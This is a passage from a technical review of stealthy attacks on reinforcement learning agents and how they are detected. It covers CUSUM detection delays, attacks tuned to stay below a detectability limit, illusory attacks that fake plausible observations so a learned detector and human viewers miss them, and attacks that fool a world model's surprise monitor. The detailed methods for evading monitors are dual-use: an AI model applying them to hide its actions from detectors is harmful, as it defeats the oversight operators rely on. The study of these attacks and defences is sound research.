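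A change can be detectable even if no single observation looks odd. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) plot random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 halfway through. The rise is invisible in the plot, but a statistic that accumulates the evidence reveals it after about 500 observations.

The evidence from one transition is the logarithm of a ratio:

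z = ln [ P_φ(s′|s, a) / P(s′|s, a) ].

Here φ is the attack policy and P_φ(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ under attack when the victim has chosen a. A positive z means the transition is more likely under attack than without one. The victim's policy cancels out of the ratio because the victim sees the true state and chooses its action by the same rule in both cases.

The CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", adds up this evidence. After each transition it updates a running total W,

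W ← max(0, W + z),

and it raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold. Without an attack, z is negative on average, so W stays near zero. Under attack, z is positive on average and W climbs. The floor at zero matters because a long quiet period would otherwise push the total far below zero, and an attack would have to make up all that ground before the alarm. The k-means detector, by contrast, judges each transition separately, so it cannot add up many weak signs.

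How fast W climbs depends on the information rate I, the average of z under attack. It is an average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

I = average of KL(P_φ(·|s, a), P(·|s, a)), with KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The average runs over the states that the victim visits in the long run under attack and the actions it chooses there. Although the policy cancels out of z, it still affects I by determining which states and actions occur.

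For large T, every test that meets the false-alarm requirement has an average delay of at least about

ln(T)/I

in the worst case, and CUSUM achieves this. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to errors in the output of language models, explains the formula simply: each observation supplies I units of evidence on average, and the alarm requires ln(T) units. An attacker that wants to stay hidden for longer therefore has to lower I. Russo and Proutiere call an attack ε-stealthy if its information rate is at most ε.

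### A worked example

Suppose that every step leads to either a good or a bad state, each with probability 0.5, and that an attack raises the probability of the bad one to 0.6. The information rate is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020.

If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000,000 steps on average, the alarm requires ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 units of evidence, and the delay is about 690 steps. The table compares this with a weaker and a stronger attack. The last column is the delay multiplied by the rise in probability.

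| Probability of the bad state under attack | Information rate I | Delay in steps | Extra bad states before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 2,760 | 138 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 690 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 38 | 15 |

Halving the rise in probability makes the delay about four times as long, so the weaker attack does more total damage before the alarm if every bad state is equally harmful. An attacker that needs results within 100 steps would still choose the strongest of the three. The false-alarm requirement affects the delay much less. Allowing only one false alarm per billion steps would raise the delay for the middle attack from 690 steps to about 1,030.

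These delays are approximations that become accurate as T grows, and the true delay can be shorter. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that a closer approximation for small changes is accurate in the limit. That approximation gives about 440 steps instead of 690. The simple formula is therefore better for comparing attacks than for guaranteeing how long an attack will go undetected.

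### An attacker that knows the false-alarm requirement

The formula also assumes that the attack does not depend on T. Ramtin and colleagues consider an attacker that knows T and chooses the attack's strength accordingly. If the attacker makes the divergence inversely proportional to T, the delay grows in proportion to T instead of ln(T). The alarm is then useless, because it takes about as long to detect the attack as to go off by mistake.

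In the example with T = 1,000,000, this attacker might raise the probability of the bad state from 0.5 to only 0.5007. By their formulas, CUSUM would need about 464,000 steps to detect the attack, which would cause about 330 extra bad states in that time, compared with 44 for the attack that raises the probability to 0.6. Ramtin and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, total damage grows fastest with T when the attack is about this weak.

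The attack is very slow because it spreads the damage over nearly half a million steps. The proof also covers only independent observations, whereas a victim's successive states depend on one another.

### One impossible transition

If the attack produces a transition that could not otherwise occur, the normal probability P(s′|s, a) is zero, so the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is I. An observer who knows the dynamics detects the attack the first time such a transition happens.

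In an environment without randomness, any altered action that changes the next state produces a transition that the victim's own action could not have caused. The standard version of Cart Pole, for example, is random only in its starting position. If the victim chooses "right" and the cart accelerates to the left, that transition could not have occurred without an attack. An attacker who alters the outcome can therefore avoid detection only if state transitions are random. For this reason, Russo and Proutiere allow a replacement action only if every state it can lead to was also possible after the victim's own action.

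### A version that the attacker can solve

The attacker tries to do the most damage while keeping I at or below ε. Russo and Proutiere give two reasons why this is hard. First, damage is discounted over time, whereas I is a long-run average, so the attacker has to find one policy that suits two different distributions of states. Second, the evidence from a replacement depends on what else the attacker does in the same situation, because the observer sees only the resulting mixture of outcomes.

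They argue that the second difficulty remains even if the attacker cares about long-run average damage. That seems too pessimistic, because the average damage is then a linear function of how often each state-action pair occurs, and I is a convex function of the same frequencies. This makes the problem a convex program, which standard solvers can handle for small tasks. The difficulty does remain for reinforcement learning, because the usual algorithms need a cost for each action that does not depend on the rest of the policy.

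Russo and Proutiere obtain such a cost by replacing I with an upper bound:

Ī = average of KL(P(·|s, ā), P(·|s, a)).

Each replacement ā now adds a fixed amount to Ī, which the attacker can calculate in advance. Ī is never smaller than I, so an attack that keeps Ī at or below ε also keeps I at or below ε. Ī is also discounted in the same way as the damage, which makes little difference when the discount factor is close to 1. With these two changes, the attacker can solve the problem as a linear program whose unknowns are the frequencies of each combination of state, chosen action and replacement.

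Using Ī for convenience makes the attacker too cautious. Suppose that in the worked example one replacement raises the probability of the bad state from 0.5 to 0.9, and that the attacker uses it in a random quarter of the steps. The observer cannot tell which steps those are, so the probability of the bad state is effectively 0.6, and I is 0.020. But Ī is a quarter of 0.37, or 0.092, which would give an estimated delay of 150 steps instead of 690.

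### Why the best attack is random

The best attack in this version of the problem generally has to choose its replacement actions at random, because only a mixture of policies reaches the detectability limit exactly. The Cart Pole attacker chose randomly between two policies for the same reason.

Random timing also makes the attack harder to detect, as the example with a quarter of the steps shows. Ī does not reflect this benefit, so an attacker that limits I directly has even more reason to randomise its timing.

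For tasks too large for a linear program, Russo and Proutiere suggest algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, or an ordinary algorithm with the reward

−r(s, a) − β(1 − γ) · ln [ P(s′|s, ā) / P(s′|s, a) ].

This objective is again a weighted sum, now of damage and evidence. An attacker that does not know the transition probabilities can learn the ratio along with its policy. The learning algorithm should be able to represent stochastic policies, because the best attack may not be deterministic.

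A defender can also use the same linear program to calculate how detectable the least detectable attack is that lowers the victim's average reward to a given level. Repeating the calculation for many levels gives a curve of damage against detectability, which the defender can use to compare policies. However, the calculation uses Ī, so the true information rate may be well below the curve, and a defender who treats the curve as a guaranteed minimum of evidence would be overconfident.

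### The stock-control experiment

Russo and Proutiere tested their attack on a simulated shop that holds up to 35 items. Each day the victim decides how many to order. Daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of six items. An item costs 2 and sells for 4, placing an order costs another 3, and storage costs 2 per item.

In this task, if the attacker orders more than the victim asked for, the shop may end the day with more stock than the victim's order could have produced, which is an impossible transition. If it orders less, the missing items look like extra sales. As long as the shop doesn't run out, ordering one item too few every day gives an information rate of about 0.086, and ordering three too few gives about 0.69. With T = 1,000,000, the delays are about 160 and 20 days, respectively.

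Three attackers faced the best policy for the shop:

- One could change an order by a limited number of items, and only in ways that avoided impossible transitions.
- One used the linear program and chose its replacements at random.
- One followed a fixed rule that maximised the reward with the penalty β.

The random attack did more damage at a lower information rate. Russo and Proutiere then chose settings at which all three attacks did similar damage: a cap of 3 items, a detectability limit of 0.21 and a penalty of β = 6.2. A CUSUM detector took roughly three times as long to detect the random attack as the one with the size cap, which is direct evidence that attacks doing similar damage can differ greatly in how quickly an observer notices them.

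The fixed-rule attacker's information rate was about 0.56 for every penalty below about 12, and zero above that. Attackers that use a weighted sum of damage and cost can show the same kind of jump.

### Attacks on a linear system

In the second experiment, the victim keeps a two-dimensional system near zero, and the attacker adds its own push to the victim's. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the total push, plus normally distributed noise. Damage is the squared distance from zero.

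In one dimension, a fixed push that moves the next state by m leaves

½ · (m/σ)²

units of evidence, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The same push is therefore harder to detect in a noisier system. The square also exposes a weakness of budgets such as the one in Lee and colleagues' look-ahead attack. With σ = 1, five shifts of 1 leave 2.5 units of evidence in total, while a single shift of 5 leaves 12.5. Concentrating a budget on the most damaging moment can make the attack much easier to detect.

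Russo and Proutiere proved that adding random noise to the push improves the attacker's trade-off between damage and evidence. For example, if the system starts at zero with σ = 1, raising the average squared distance by 0.1 with a fixed shift produces 0.05 units of evidence. Doing so with a little extra noise produces only about 0.0023, because a slightly wider spread of outcomes still looks normal. Once the system is away from zero, pushing it further in the same direction becomes more effective, so the best attack of this type combines a push with noise.

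A parameter β sets the weight given to damage relative to evidence of the attack. In the simulated system, a hidden attack existed only for β below about 0.373. At higher values, the attacker's best strategy is to make the system unstable, which is obvious to any observer. Russo and Proutiere ran attacks with β = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35. As β increased toward the limit, the distance from zero and the information rate both rose, and the system came closer to instability.

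More recent work on sensor attacks also finds that equally damaging attacks can differ in detectability. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) compares two constant sensor errors with the same impact on a system's state estimate. The detector's statistic stayed above the alarm threshold with one error, but with the other it crossed the threshold just after the attack began and soon fell back. An operator who stops the system at the first crossing would have caught both attacks.

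### Continuous time and short attacks

Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, extended this approach to nonlinear systems that run in continuous time. Their attacker takes over the control input and disguises its signal as natural disturbance. It maximises

expected cost to the victim − λ · D,

where D is the KL divergence between the whole disturbance signal with and without the attack. A larger λ makes the attacker more cautious.

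In this setting the best attack adds a push that depends only on the state and the time. Adding noise no longer helps, because an observer can measure the strength of the noise exactly from any stretch of a continuous recording and so detect even a slight change. In practice, computers sample signals at intervals, which makes attacks somewhat harder to detect.

An attacker with a simulator can calculate its push without an explicit model. It simulates many futures with only natural disturbances, weights each one exponentially by the damage done, and takes the weighted average of their initial disturbances. Patil and colleagues demonstrated this on cruise control and on a simulated vehicle navigating a space. They also derived a controller designed to limit the damage from such an attacker.

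They use another result that suits short attacks better than the formula for delay. For any test, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing the attack add up to at least

1 − √(D/2).

An attack that leaves 0.02 units of evidence per step has D = 0.2 after 10 steps. The two error probabilities then add up to at least 0.68, compared with 1 for pure guessing, so no observer can reliably recognise an attack this brief. However, Patil and colleagues caution that KL divergence may not be the right measure when there is little data.

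### What each side has to know

The information rate describes detection by an ideal observer who knows both the normal transition probabilities and the attack policy, as CUSUM requires. A real operator rarely knows the attack policy. For this case, Russo and Proutiere tested a detector that estimates the attacked transition probabilities from recent data. Because the start of the attack was unknown, the detector ran 38 estimates in parallel, using the last 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 190 transitions. Assuming an ideal observer is cautious for the attacker, because other tests with the same false-alarm rate detect the attack no faster than the best test.

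The attacker must also see the true state and the victim's action at every step, and it needs the transition probabilities or a good estimate of them. An attacker with a poor estimate might treat a transition as common when it never occurs, and reveal itself with a single replacement.

The attack requires a victim that keeps a fixed policy and cannot see the action that reaches the environment. In a physical system, a sensor on the motor could let the victim see that action, unless the attacker can also falsify the sensor's readings. Rewards can also reveal the attack if they depend on the executed action instead of the intended one. Such rewards add a second KL divergence to the information rate, and a deterministic reward can reveal a replaced action immediately.

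The theory also assumes a process that runs indefinitely and settles into a stable pattern. A shop that orders stock every day fits this assumption better than a game that ends after a few hundred steps.

Russo and Proutiere left ways of making attacks easier to detect to later work. One option is for the victim to test the system with its own actions. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a controller that does this for attacks on sensors. It chooses the control input that maximizes the KL divergence between the expected readings with and without an attack, considering only inputs that keep the system safe in both cases.

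## Attacks on observations that keep the victim's experience plausible

An attacker that alters actions can reveal itself through a single impossible transition. One that alters observations can avoid this because it controls what the victim sees. It can show the victim a false state, work out what would follow from the victim's action in that state, and show the result as the next observation.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) calls this an illusory attack. The paper compares it to security incidents in which attackers fed pre-recorded normal pictures to surveillance cameras or, in the Stuxnet attack, normal readings to an industrial control panel.

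### Matching whole episodes

The victim's record of an episode is the sequence of its observations and actions, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on. Let P be the probability distribution of these records without an attack and P′ the distribution under attack. The attacker's problem is to

minimise the victim's expected return, subject to KL(P′, P) ≤ κ,

where κ is the most divergence the attacker allows itself. An illusory attack is perfect if the two distributions are identical, so that κ = 0, while the true states and rewards differ. No test of the victim's records can detect such an attack, however many episodes the victim collects. With κ above zero the illusion is approximate.

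The divergence of a whole record is the sum of the divergences at each step, so its average per step is the information rate that determines the detection delay. Observations add a complication, because the attacker may remember the whole episode and make each false reading depend on all the earlier ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues list what a victim with enough data can check:

- whether each observation is a possible state,
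- whether it follows the previous observation and action with the normal frequency,
- whether still earlier observations help to predict it, which they cannot do in a Markov decision process.

Checking against earlier observations takes far more data. Suppose normal readings are independent coin tosses and the attacker repeats the reading from two steps before. Over many episodes, every pair of consecutive readings appears as often as it should, and the pattern is visible only when three readings are compared. For this reason, the approximate attack that Franzmeyer and colleagues tested has to imitate only the step from one observation to the next.

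### Two loading bays

A robot has to collect a parcel that is equally likely to be in the left or the right loading bay. A sensor reports the bay, the robot drives there, and it earns one point if it finds the parcel. An attacker that always reports the wrong bay lowers the average return from 1 to 0. The robot still reads "left" and drives left in half of the episodes, and reads "right" and drives right in the other half. The divergence between its records with and without the attack is therefore zero, even though each false reading is as far from the truth as possible.

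The attacker has to be consistent across readings. Suppose the sensor takes a second reading when the robot is halfway there. If the attacker swaps both readings, they agree and remain plausible. If it instead tosses a coin for each reading to decide whether to swap it, the two readings disagree in half of the episodes. Parcels don't normally move between bays, so a single disagreement reveals the attack, like the impossible step in the 3-by-3 maze.

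A later observation that the attacker cannot alter also exposes the attack. If the robot's gripper has a touch sensor, the sensor detects no object when the gripper closes in the first episode. The reward would reveal the attack just as quickly, since the robot used to earn a point every time. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore assume that the victim receives no trustworthy reward after training, and argue that rewards are often too rare or too late to be informative.

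### Unequal odds

Now suppose the parcel is in the left bay in only a third of the episodes. An attacker that always swaps the reading makes the sensor report "left" two thirds of the time, which an observer will notice after enough episodes. The attacker can instead make the sensor always report "right" when the parcel is on the left, and report "left" half of the time when the parcel is on the right. The sensor then reports "left" in a third of the episodes, which matches how often the parcel is there, but it is wrong in two thirds of them.

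Unequal odds therefore limit the damage a perfect illusion can do, but don't rule one out. If the rarer bay has probability p, a perfect attack can mislead the robot in at most a fraction 2p of episodes. This limit is 2% at odds of 1 to 99, and zero if the parcel is always in the same bay.

An attacker that accepts some divergence can do more. The delays in the table assume an ideal observer who accepts one false alarm per million episodes.

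| "Left" reports when the parcel is on the right | Episodes with a wrong report | Divergence per episode | Delay in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0 | never detected |
| 75% | 83% | 0.059 | 235 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.231 | 60 |

### A penalty that adjusts itself

As with other caps, the attacker can turn the limit κ into a penalty λ on the divergence D. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe dual ascent, which adjusts λ during training instead of fixing it in advance. The algorithm improves the attack policy for the current λ, measures D, and then updates

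λ ← max(0, λ + η · (D − κ)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the attack is too conspicuous and falls when the attacker has divergence to spare.

In the example with unequal odds, let κ be 0.059 and suppose the victim loses one point for each wrong report. At λ = 0 the attacker always swaps, D is 0.231, and λ starts to rise. The attacker continues to swap every time until λ passes about 0.72, then swaps less and less often until λ settles near 1.44 and D reaches the limit.

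If the victim instead loses 10 points for each wrong report, an attacker with λ fixed at 1.44 goes back to swapping every time and exceeds the limit almost fourfold. Dual ascent raises λ to about 14.4 and restores the earlier behaviour. With dual ascent, the designer sets a limit on evidence, which means the same in every task, and doesn't have to guess how to weight evidence against damage.

With the moving penalty, attack policies from the middle of training can break the limit, and λ can oscillate if η is too large. The algorithm must also re-estimate D after every round, and Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that D is hard to estimate. With N samples of d-dimensional observations, the error of a standard density estimate shrinks only as N^(−4/(4+d)). Halving the error takes 4 times as much data for Cart Pole, which has 4-dimensional observations, and 38 times as much for HalfCheetah,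 which has 17-dimensional observations.

The implementation uses a distance instead of the divergence. At each step, the attacker loses reward in proportion to the largest gap between the false observation and the one the environment would have produced from the previous false observation and the victim's action. Across a grid of fixed λ values, the results hardly changed between 1 and 1,000. Below 1 the attacks were not illusory, and above 1,000 the attacker did not change the observations. A fixed weight therefore caused less trouble in these tasks than the parcel example suggests.

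With this substitution, however, the attack doesn't satisfy any finite κ. The four test environments have no randomness after the start, so any gap makes the true divergence infinite. The approximate attack instead relies on an imperfect detector tolerating the gap.

### Damage and detection in four tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the illusory attacks in Cart Pole, Pendulum (in which the victim swings a pendulum upright and holds it there) and the simulated robot environments Hopper and HalfCheetah. They compared them with the learned attack SA-RL and, in Cart Pole only, with a minimum-norm attack, which requires discrete actions. They capped the perturbations of SA-RL, the minimum-norm attack and the approximate illusory attack at 5% or 20% of the normalised observation. Each result comes from five training runs with 200 episodes each.

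The perfect attack was built by hand. It mirrors the starting state, so if the real pole leans slightly left, the victim sees it lean right by the same amount. The environment's own simulator then generates everything the victim sees, so the victim balances a simulated pole while the real one falls. Because every starting state in these tasks is as likely as its mirror image, the victim's observations are statistically indistinguishable from those of an unattacked episode. The attack has no limit on how much it can change the observations.

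The detector was a small neural network trained to predict the next observation. It flagged an episode if any observation differed from the prediction by more than a threshold, which was set to give 3% false alarms. The table shows the victim's average return with the 20% limit.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Approximate illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
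| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | −1,170 | −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | −179 | 6 |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | −158 | 679 |

The detector flagged 96% to 100% of episodes under SA-RL, but only 3.5% to 4.9% under the approximate illusory attack and 3.1% to 3.6% under the perfect one. It also flagged 3.1% to 3.4% of undisturbed episodes, so it caught almost none of the illusory attacks.

The approximate attack did as much damage as SA-RL in Cart Pole, 18% less in Pendulum and 35% less in each of the robot tasks. The perfect attack did 4% less damage than SA-RL in Cart Pole, 15% less in Pendulum, 39% less in HalfCheetah and 84% less in Hopper. A stronger perfect illusion may be possible in Hopper, because mirroring is just one way to build one and nobody optimised it for damage. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the Hopper robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

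With the 5% limit, the minimum-norm attack lowered the Cart Pole victim's score by only 15 points out of 500, yet the detector flagged 96% of the episodes. The perfect illusion was inconspicuous, even though its perturbations could be any size.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also calculate the damage assuming that detection undoes it completely. In HalfCheetah, SA-RL's damage then drops from about 4,240 points to 120, while the approximate illusory attack still causes 2,640. This adjustment overstates the benefit of detection in Cart Pole, where the pole falls after nine steps, leaving hardly any time to respond to an alarm.

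The end of an episode can also reveal an illusory attack. Under the perfect attack in Cart Pole, the real pole falls after about 30 steps, although the victim has just seen it upright. Normal episodes last 500 steps, so an operator who knows when episodes end can detect the attack from the episode's length alone. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that episodes never end.

The detector is also simple, judging one transition at a time without adding up small errors. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that adding them up is pointless without randomness, since one impossible transition is enough to reveal an attack. That is true if the detector has an exact model. A detector with an approximate model has to tolerate small errors, but if those errors always point the same way, they are evidence of an attack, which this detector ignores.

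*DEXTER*, a detector from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), looks for such patterns. It extracts features from a window of successive observations, because faults in real sensors are often correlated over time. It generally did better than the detector PEDM on minor anomalies and worse on severe ones. Such a detector would be harder for the approximate attack to evade, but not for the perfect one.

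### Ten people watching videos

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people notice the attacks. Ten graduate-level students, who didn't know the purpose of the study, watched an undisturbed video of Pendulum and one of Cart Pole. They then watched 18 Pendulum clips of 100 frames each and 24 Cart Pole clips of 10 frames each, and marked whether each clip showed the same system as the undisturbed video.

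| Clip | Marked as different, Pendulum | Marked as different, Cart Pole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Approximate illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-RL | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| Minimum-norm attack | not tested | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The participants clearly noticed the two ordinary attacks, which make the cart or the pendulum appear to jump. They did not reject the illusory clips more often than the undisturbed ones, but the study is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. For each game and type of clip, nine people judged six clips each, and a sample of 54 answers could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. They also rejected a third of the undisturbed clips, so many participants were probably guessing. Ten frames of Cart Pole cover only a fifth of a second of simulated time, and an operator who watches a familiar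 machine all day might do better.

### What the attacker has to know

An illusory attacker needs the true state, the victim's actions and a good model of the environment. In the experiments, it had access to the simulator itself. Training the approximate attack took about twice as long as training SA-RL.

Errors in the attacker's model leave evidence of the attack. If a reading carries random noise and the attacker's predictions are off by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, each step adds 0.005 nats of evidence. An ideal observer who accepts one false alarm per 1,000,000 steps then detects the attack after about 2,760 steps.

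Real victims rarely have an exact model of their environment, so an attacker may not need to match the true environment. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (2025) calls an illusion plausible if some state in the robot's own model is compatible with what the robot has concluded from its readings. A robot with a crude model is easier to fool by this standard, but a separate monitor with a better model may still notice the illusion.

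The attacker can also work with less knowledge if it starts while the victim is still learning. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attacker that randomly replaces the states the victim perceives and doesn't need to know the exact transition probabilities. Ten states can be relabelled in 3,628,800 ways, and a victim that has only seen the false labels has no normal observations to compare them with.

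### A second source of information

Making the victim more robust helped little against illusory attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two defences, ATLA and randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the victim's observations. They scored each attack's damage as a percentage of the highest damage in each task. With the 20% limit, smoothing lowered SA-RL's average score from 87 to 62, but it lowered the approximate illusory attack's score only from 67 to 59 and the perfect illusory attack's from 57 to 53. With ATLA, the perfect attack's score rose to 65.

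They therefore recommend giving the victim an observation channel that the attacker cannot alter, which they call reality feedback. In Cart Pole, they let the victim see either the true pole or the true cart while the attacker falsified the rest. A victim without special training scored about 10 points with true pole readings and 9 with true cart readings, so the extra information alone did not help. After training alongside an illusory attacker, the victim scored 182 with true pole readings, still far below its normal 500, and only 16 with true cart readings. The trusted channel has to carry information that matters for the task, and the victim has to learn to rely on it.

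Detection requires less of the second source. Suppose the robot at the loading bays, again with equal odds, has a second sensor that is right only 60% of the time. Normally the two sensors agree in 60% of episodes. Under the perfect attack they agree in 40%, which gives 0.081 units of evidence per episode, so the ideal observer would detect the attack after about 170 episodes. The second sensor is nearly useless for finding parcels, but it is enough to reveal a perfect attack as long as the attacker can't tamper with it.

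### False pictures that follow from one another

Victims that see camera images are harder to deceive in this way, because the attacker has to generate whole images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that the 2022 method does not scale to images, and proposes an attack called SHIFT. It uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce the next image so that it fits the recent history. The victim's Q-values steer the model towards images that lead to bad actions.

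SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues the true history but changes something important in it, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues the false history the victim has already seen, for example by making a car seem to have passed the crossing when it hasn't. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, a victim with a diffusion-based defence scored 29 points under PA-AD, 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I.

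An ordinary DQN victim in the same game scored 34.1 points undisturbed, 12.2 when SHIFT-I attacked at every step, and only 6.2 when it attacked at a quarter of the steps. The quarter figure understates the interference, because SHIFT-I keeps generating false images between attacks, without steering them, to keep the victim's experience consistent. The victim never sees a true image, so both attacks alter the same number of observations.

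SHIFT's standard of plausibility is also weaker than a perfect illusion's. A picture fits the history if it has any chance of coming next. An attacker could meet this standard while showing rare events far too often, and an observer who counted them would notice. The experiments measure fit by how much successive pictures differ, so a frozen picture would score perfectly.

Sun and colleagues argue that no existing attack changes what the picture means, fits the history and stays close to the true state all at once. SHIFT-I gives up closeness to the true state, and they point out that a single true picture can expose the attack if it arrives before the harm is done. Wang and colleagues included a simplified illusory attack among the comparisons for CIVA. They replaced the divergence between episodes with a distance for each frame and kept the penalty at a fixed weight, so the comparison provides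 little evidence about attacks that match whole episodes.

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how much consistency helps in *Spoofing the Latent State*. Their victim, LeWorldModel, plans by predicting how the scene will look after various actions and comparing the predictions with a picture of the goal. The attacker changes each pixel of the camera picture by at most 4/255 to make the victim register a block in the wrong place. It computes the changes from the network's gradients, without a learned attack policy. In a block-pushing task, the attack reduced the success rate from about 87% to 35%.

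LeWorldModel has a built-in monitor, called surprise, that compares each frame with the model's prediction. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged every clip that contained a single false frame, but only 57% of the clips in which all the frames were false but consistent with one another.

When the attack altered the goal picture instead, the success rate fell to 32%, and the monitor could not detect the change because the victim never predicts the goal. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest checking the goal picture against the first camera picture. They did not test this defence, and they warn that attackers who know about a detector routinely get past it.

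## Whether a learned attack works on other inputs and other victims

Most of the attackers described so far were tested on the same victim they trained against. In practice, an attacker may have to train on one victim and attack another, or train in a simulator and attack a real machine. Whether the attack still works depends on what changes after training: the inputs, the victim, its learning algorithm or architecture, the task, or the physical system.

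Transfer also depends on whether the attacker reuses a single perturbation, such as adding 2 degrees to the pole's angle in Cart Pole, or a policy that decides when to attack. Suppose an attacker has learned to strike when the pole leans left because its victim recovers slowly from that position. A second victim that recovers slowly when the pole leans right may react just as badly to the same false angle, but the attacker will keep striking when the pole leans left, where this victim can easily recover.

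### New inputs, same victim

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether one perturbation can work for a whole episode. One victim, which drove a car in the simulator TORCS, earned 571 points in the first 500 frames without an attack. With perturbations limited to ε = 0.05, computing a new one for every frame cut the score to 12. A single perturbation, computed from the first 60 frames and added to all later ones, cut it to 27. Random noise of the same size did not lower the score.

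Pan and colleagues got almost the same result, 30 points, when they made the pattern from only 12 of the 60 frames, those in which the victim's Q-values differed most between actions. The 12 frames with the smallest differences gave a much weaker pattern, which left the victim with 303 points. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, a fixed pattern did no damage at a limit of ε = 0.005, but it cut the return from 8,257 to 1,498 when the limit was doubled.

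The best evidence on whether attack policies work on new inputs comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that change a picture step by step until the classifier gets it wrong. At each step the attacker receives the picture, the correct label and the classifier's probabilities, but never the classifier's parameters. It changes five of the picture's 3,072 colour values by up to 0.05 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sends the result to the classifier, which counts as one query.

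Domico and colleagues trained attackers for two separate objectives. The largest-loss attacker earns a reward whenever the log-probability of the correct label falls, and the total change to the picture may not exceed 0.3 in the Euclidean norm. The smallest-perturbation attacker has no such cap. Its reward at each step is

(drop in log-probability) − c · (increase in the size of the perturbation),

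with c = 0.01 or 0.001, depending on the data set. This is a weighted sum of damage and cost for a single picture. The reward formula as printed attaches c to the damage instead, but the rule for accepting changes and the reported results both fit the version above.

The victims were two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Each attacker trained on half of the test pictures from CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) or SVHN (house numbers) and attacked the other half. The table gives the share of unseen pictures on which each attack succeeded, with the average number of queries per success in brackets. Square is an established attack that tries random square-shaped changes.

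| Data and victim | Largest loss | Smallest perturbation | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% (315) | 62% (155) | 53% (335) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% (259) | 55% (103) | 61% (350) |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28% (332) | 17% (148) | 31% (344) |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% (285) | 53% (249) | 48% (263) |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% (255) | 65% (186) | 48% (273) |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32% (344) | 18% (192) | 29% (262) |

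In every case, success on unseen pictures was within 4 percentage points of success on the training pictures, so the attackers had not memorised individual pictures. Some of this consistency doesn't come from learning, because both attackers discard any change that fails to improve their objective, and that rule works on any picture. Training raised the largest-loss attacker's success rate by 9% to 13% on average, depending on the victim, and the smallest-perturbation attacker's by 5% to 10%.

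Domico and colleagues report up to 17% more successes than existing attacks with 31% fewer queries. Those figures compare the smallest-perturbation attacker with Square on VGG-16 and SVHN, where the learned attacker made larger changes (0.42 on average against 0.30). When the changes were equally large, the largest-loss attacker's success rate was 12 percentage points higher than Square's, and it used 7% fewer queries. Oddly, the smallest-perturbation attacker was penalised for the size of its changes but still made larger ones than Square, which has a cap. Domico and colleagues suggest that a limit is harder to learn from rewards than to enforce directly.

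They trained a separate attacker for each classifier and did not test any attacker on a different classifier. They expect an attacker trained on one classifier to adapt to a new one faster than an attacker starting from scratch, but leave testing this to later work.

### A new victim for the same task

This test is much older for single perturbations. In 2017 Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and each of their three algorithms, they trained five agents from different random starting points and kept up to three that came within 20% of the best score. For every available pair of agents, they computed perturbations on one, applied them to the other, and averaged the scores over ten episodes.

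Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim. They did the most when the attacker used the victim's own network, less when it used another agent trained with the same algorithm, and the least when the algorithms differed. Huang and colleagues plot the losses separately for each game, algorithm and perturbation limit, and give no overall figure for how much the attacks weakened. In most games, even perturbations from an agent trained with a different algorithm lowered the victim's score considerably, especially at larger limits.

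Perturbations concentrated in a few pixels transferred best. For most games and algorithms, they did nearly as much damage when transferred between algorithms as when the attacker had full access to the victim. One likely reason is that they change what the picture shows. A fake ball in Pong should mislead any agent that follows the ball, whereas a faint pattern spread over the whole picture exploits details of one network.

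All the agents had the same network architecture, so these results don't show whether perturbations also transfer between architectures.

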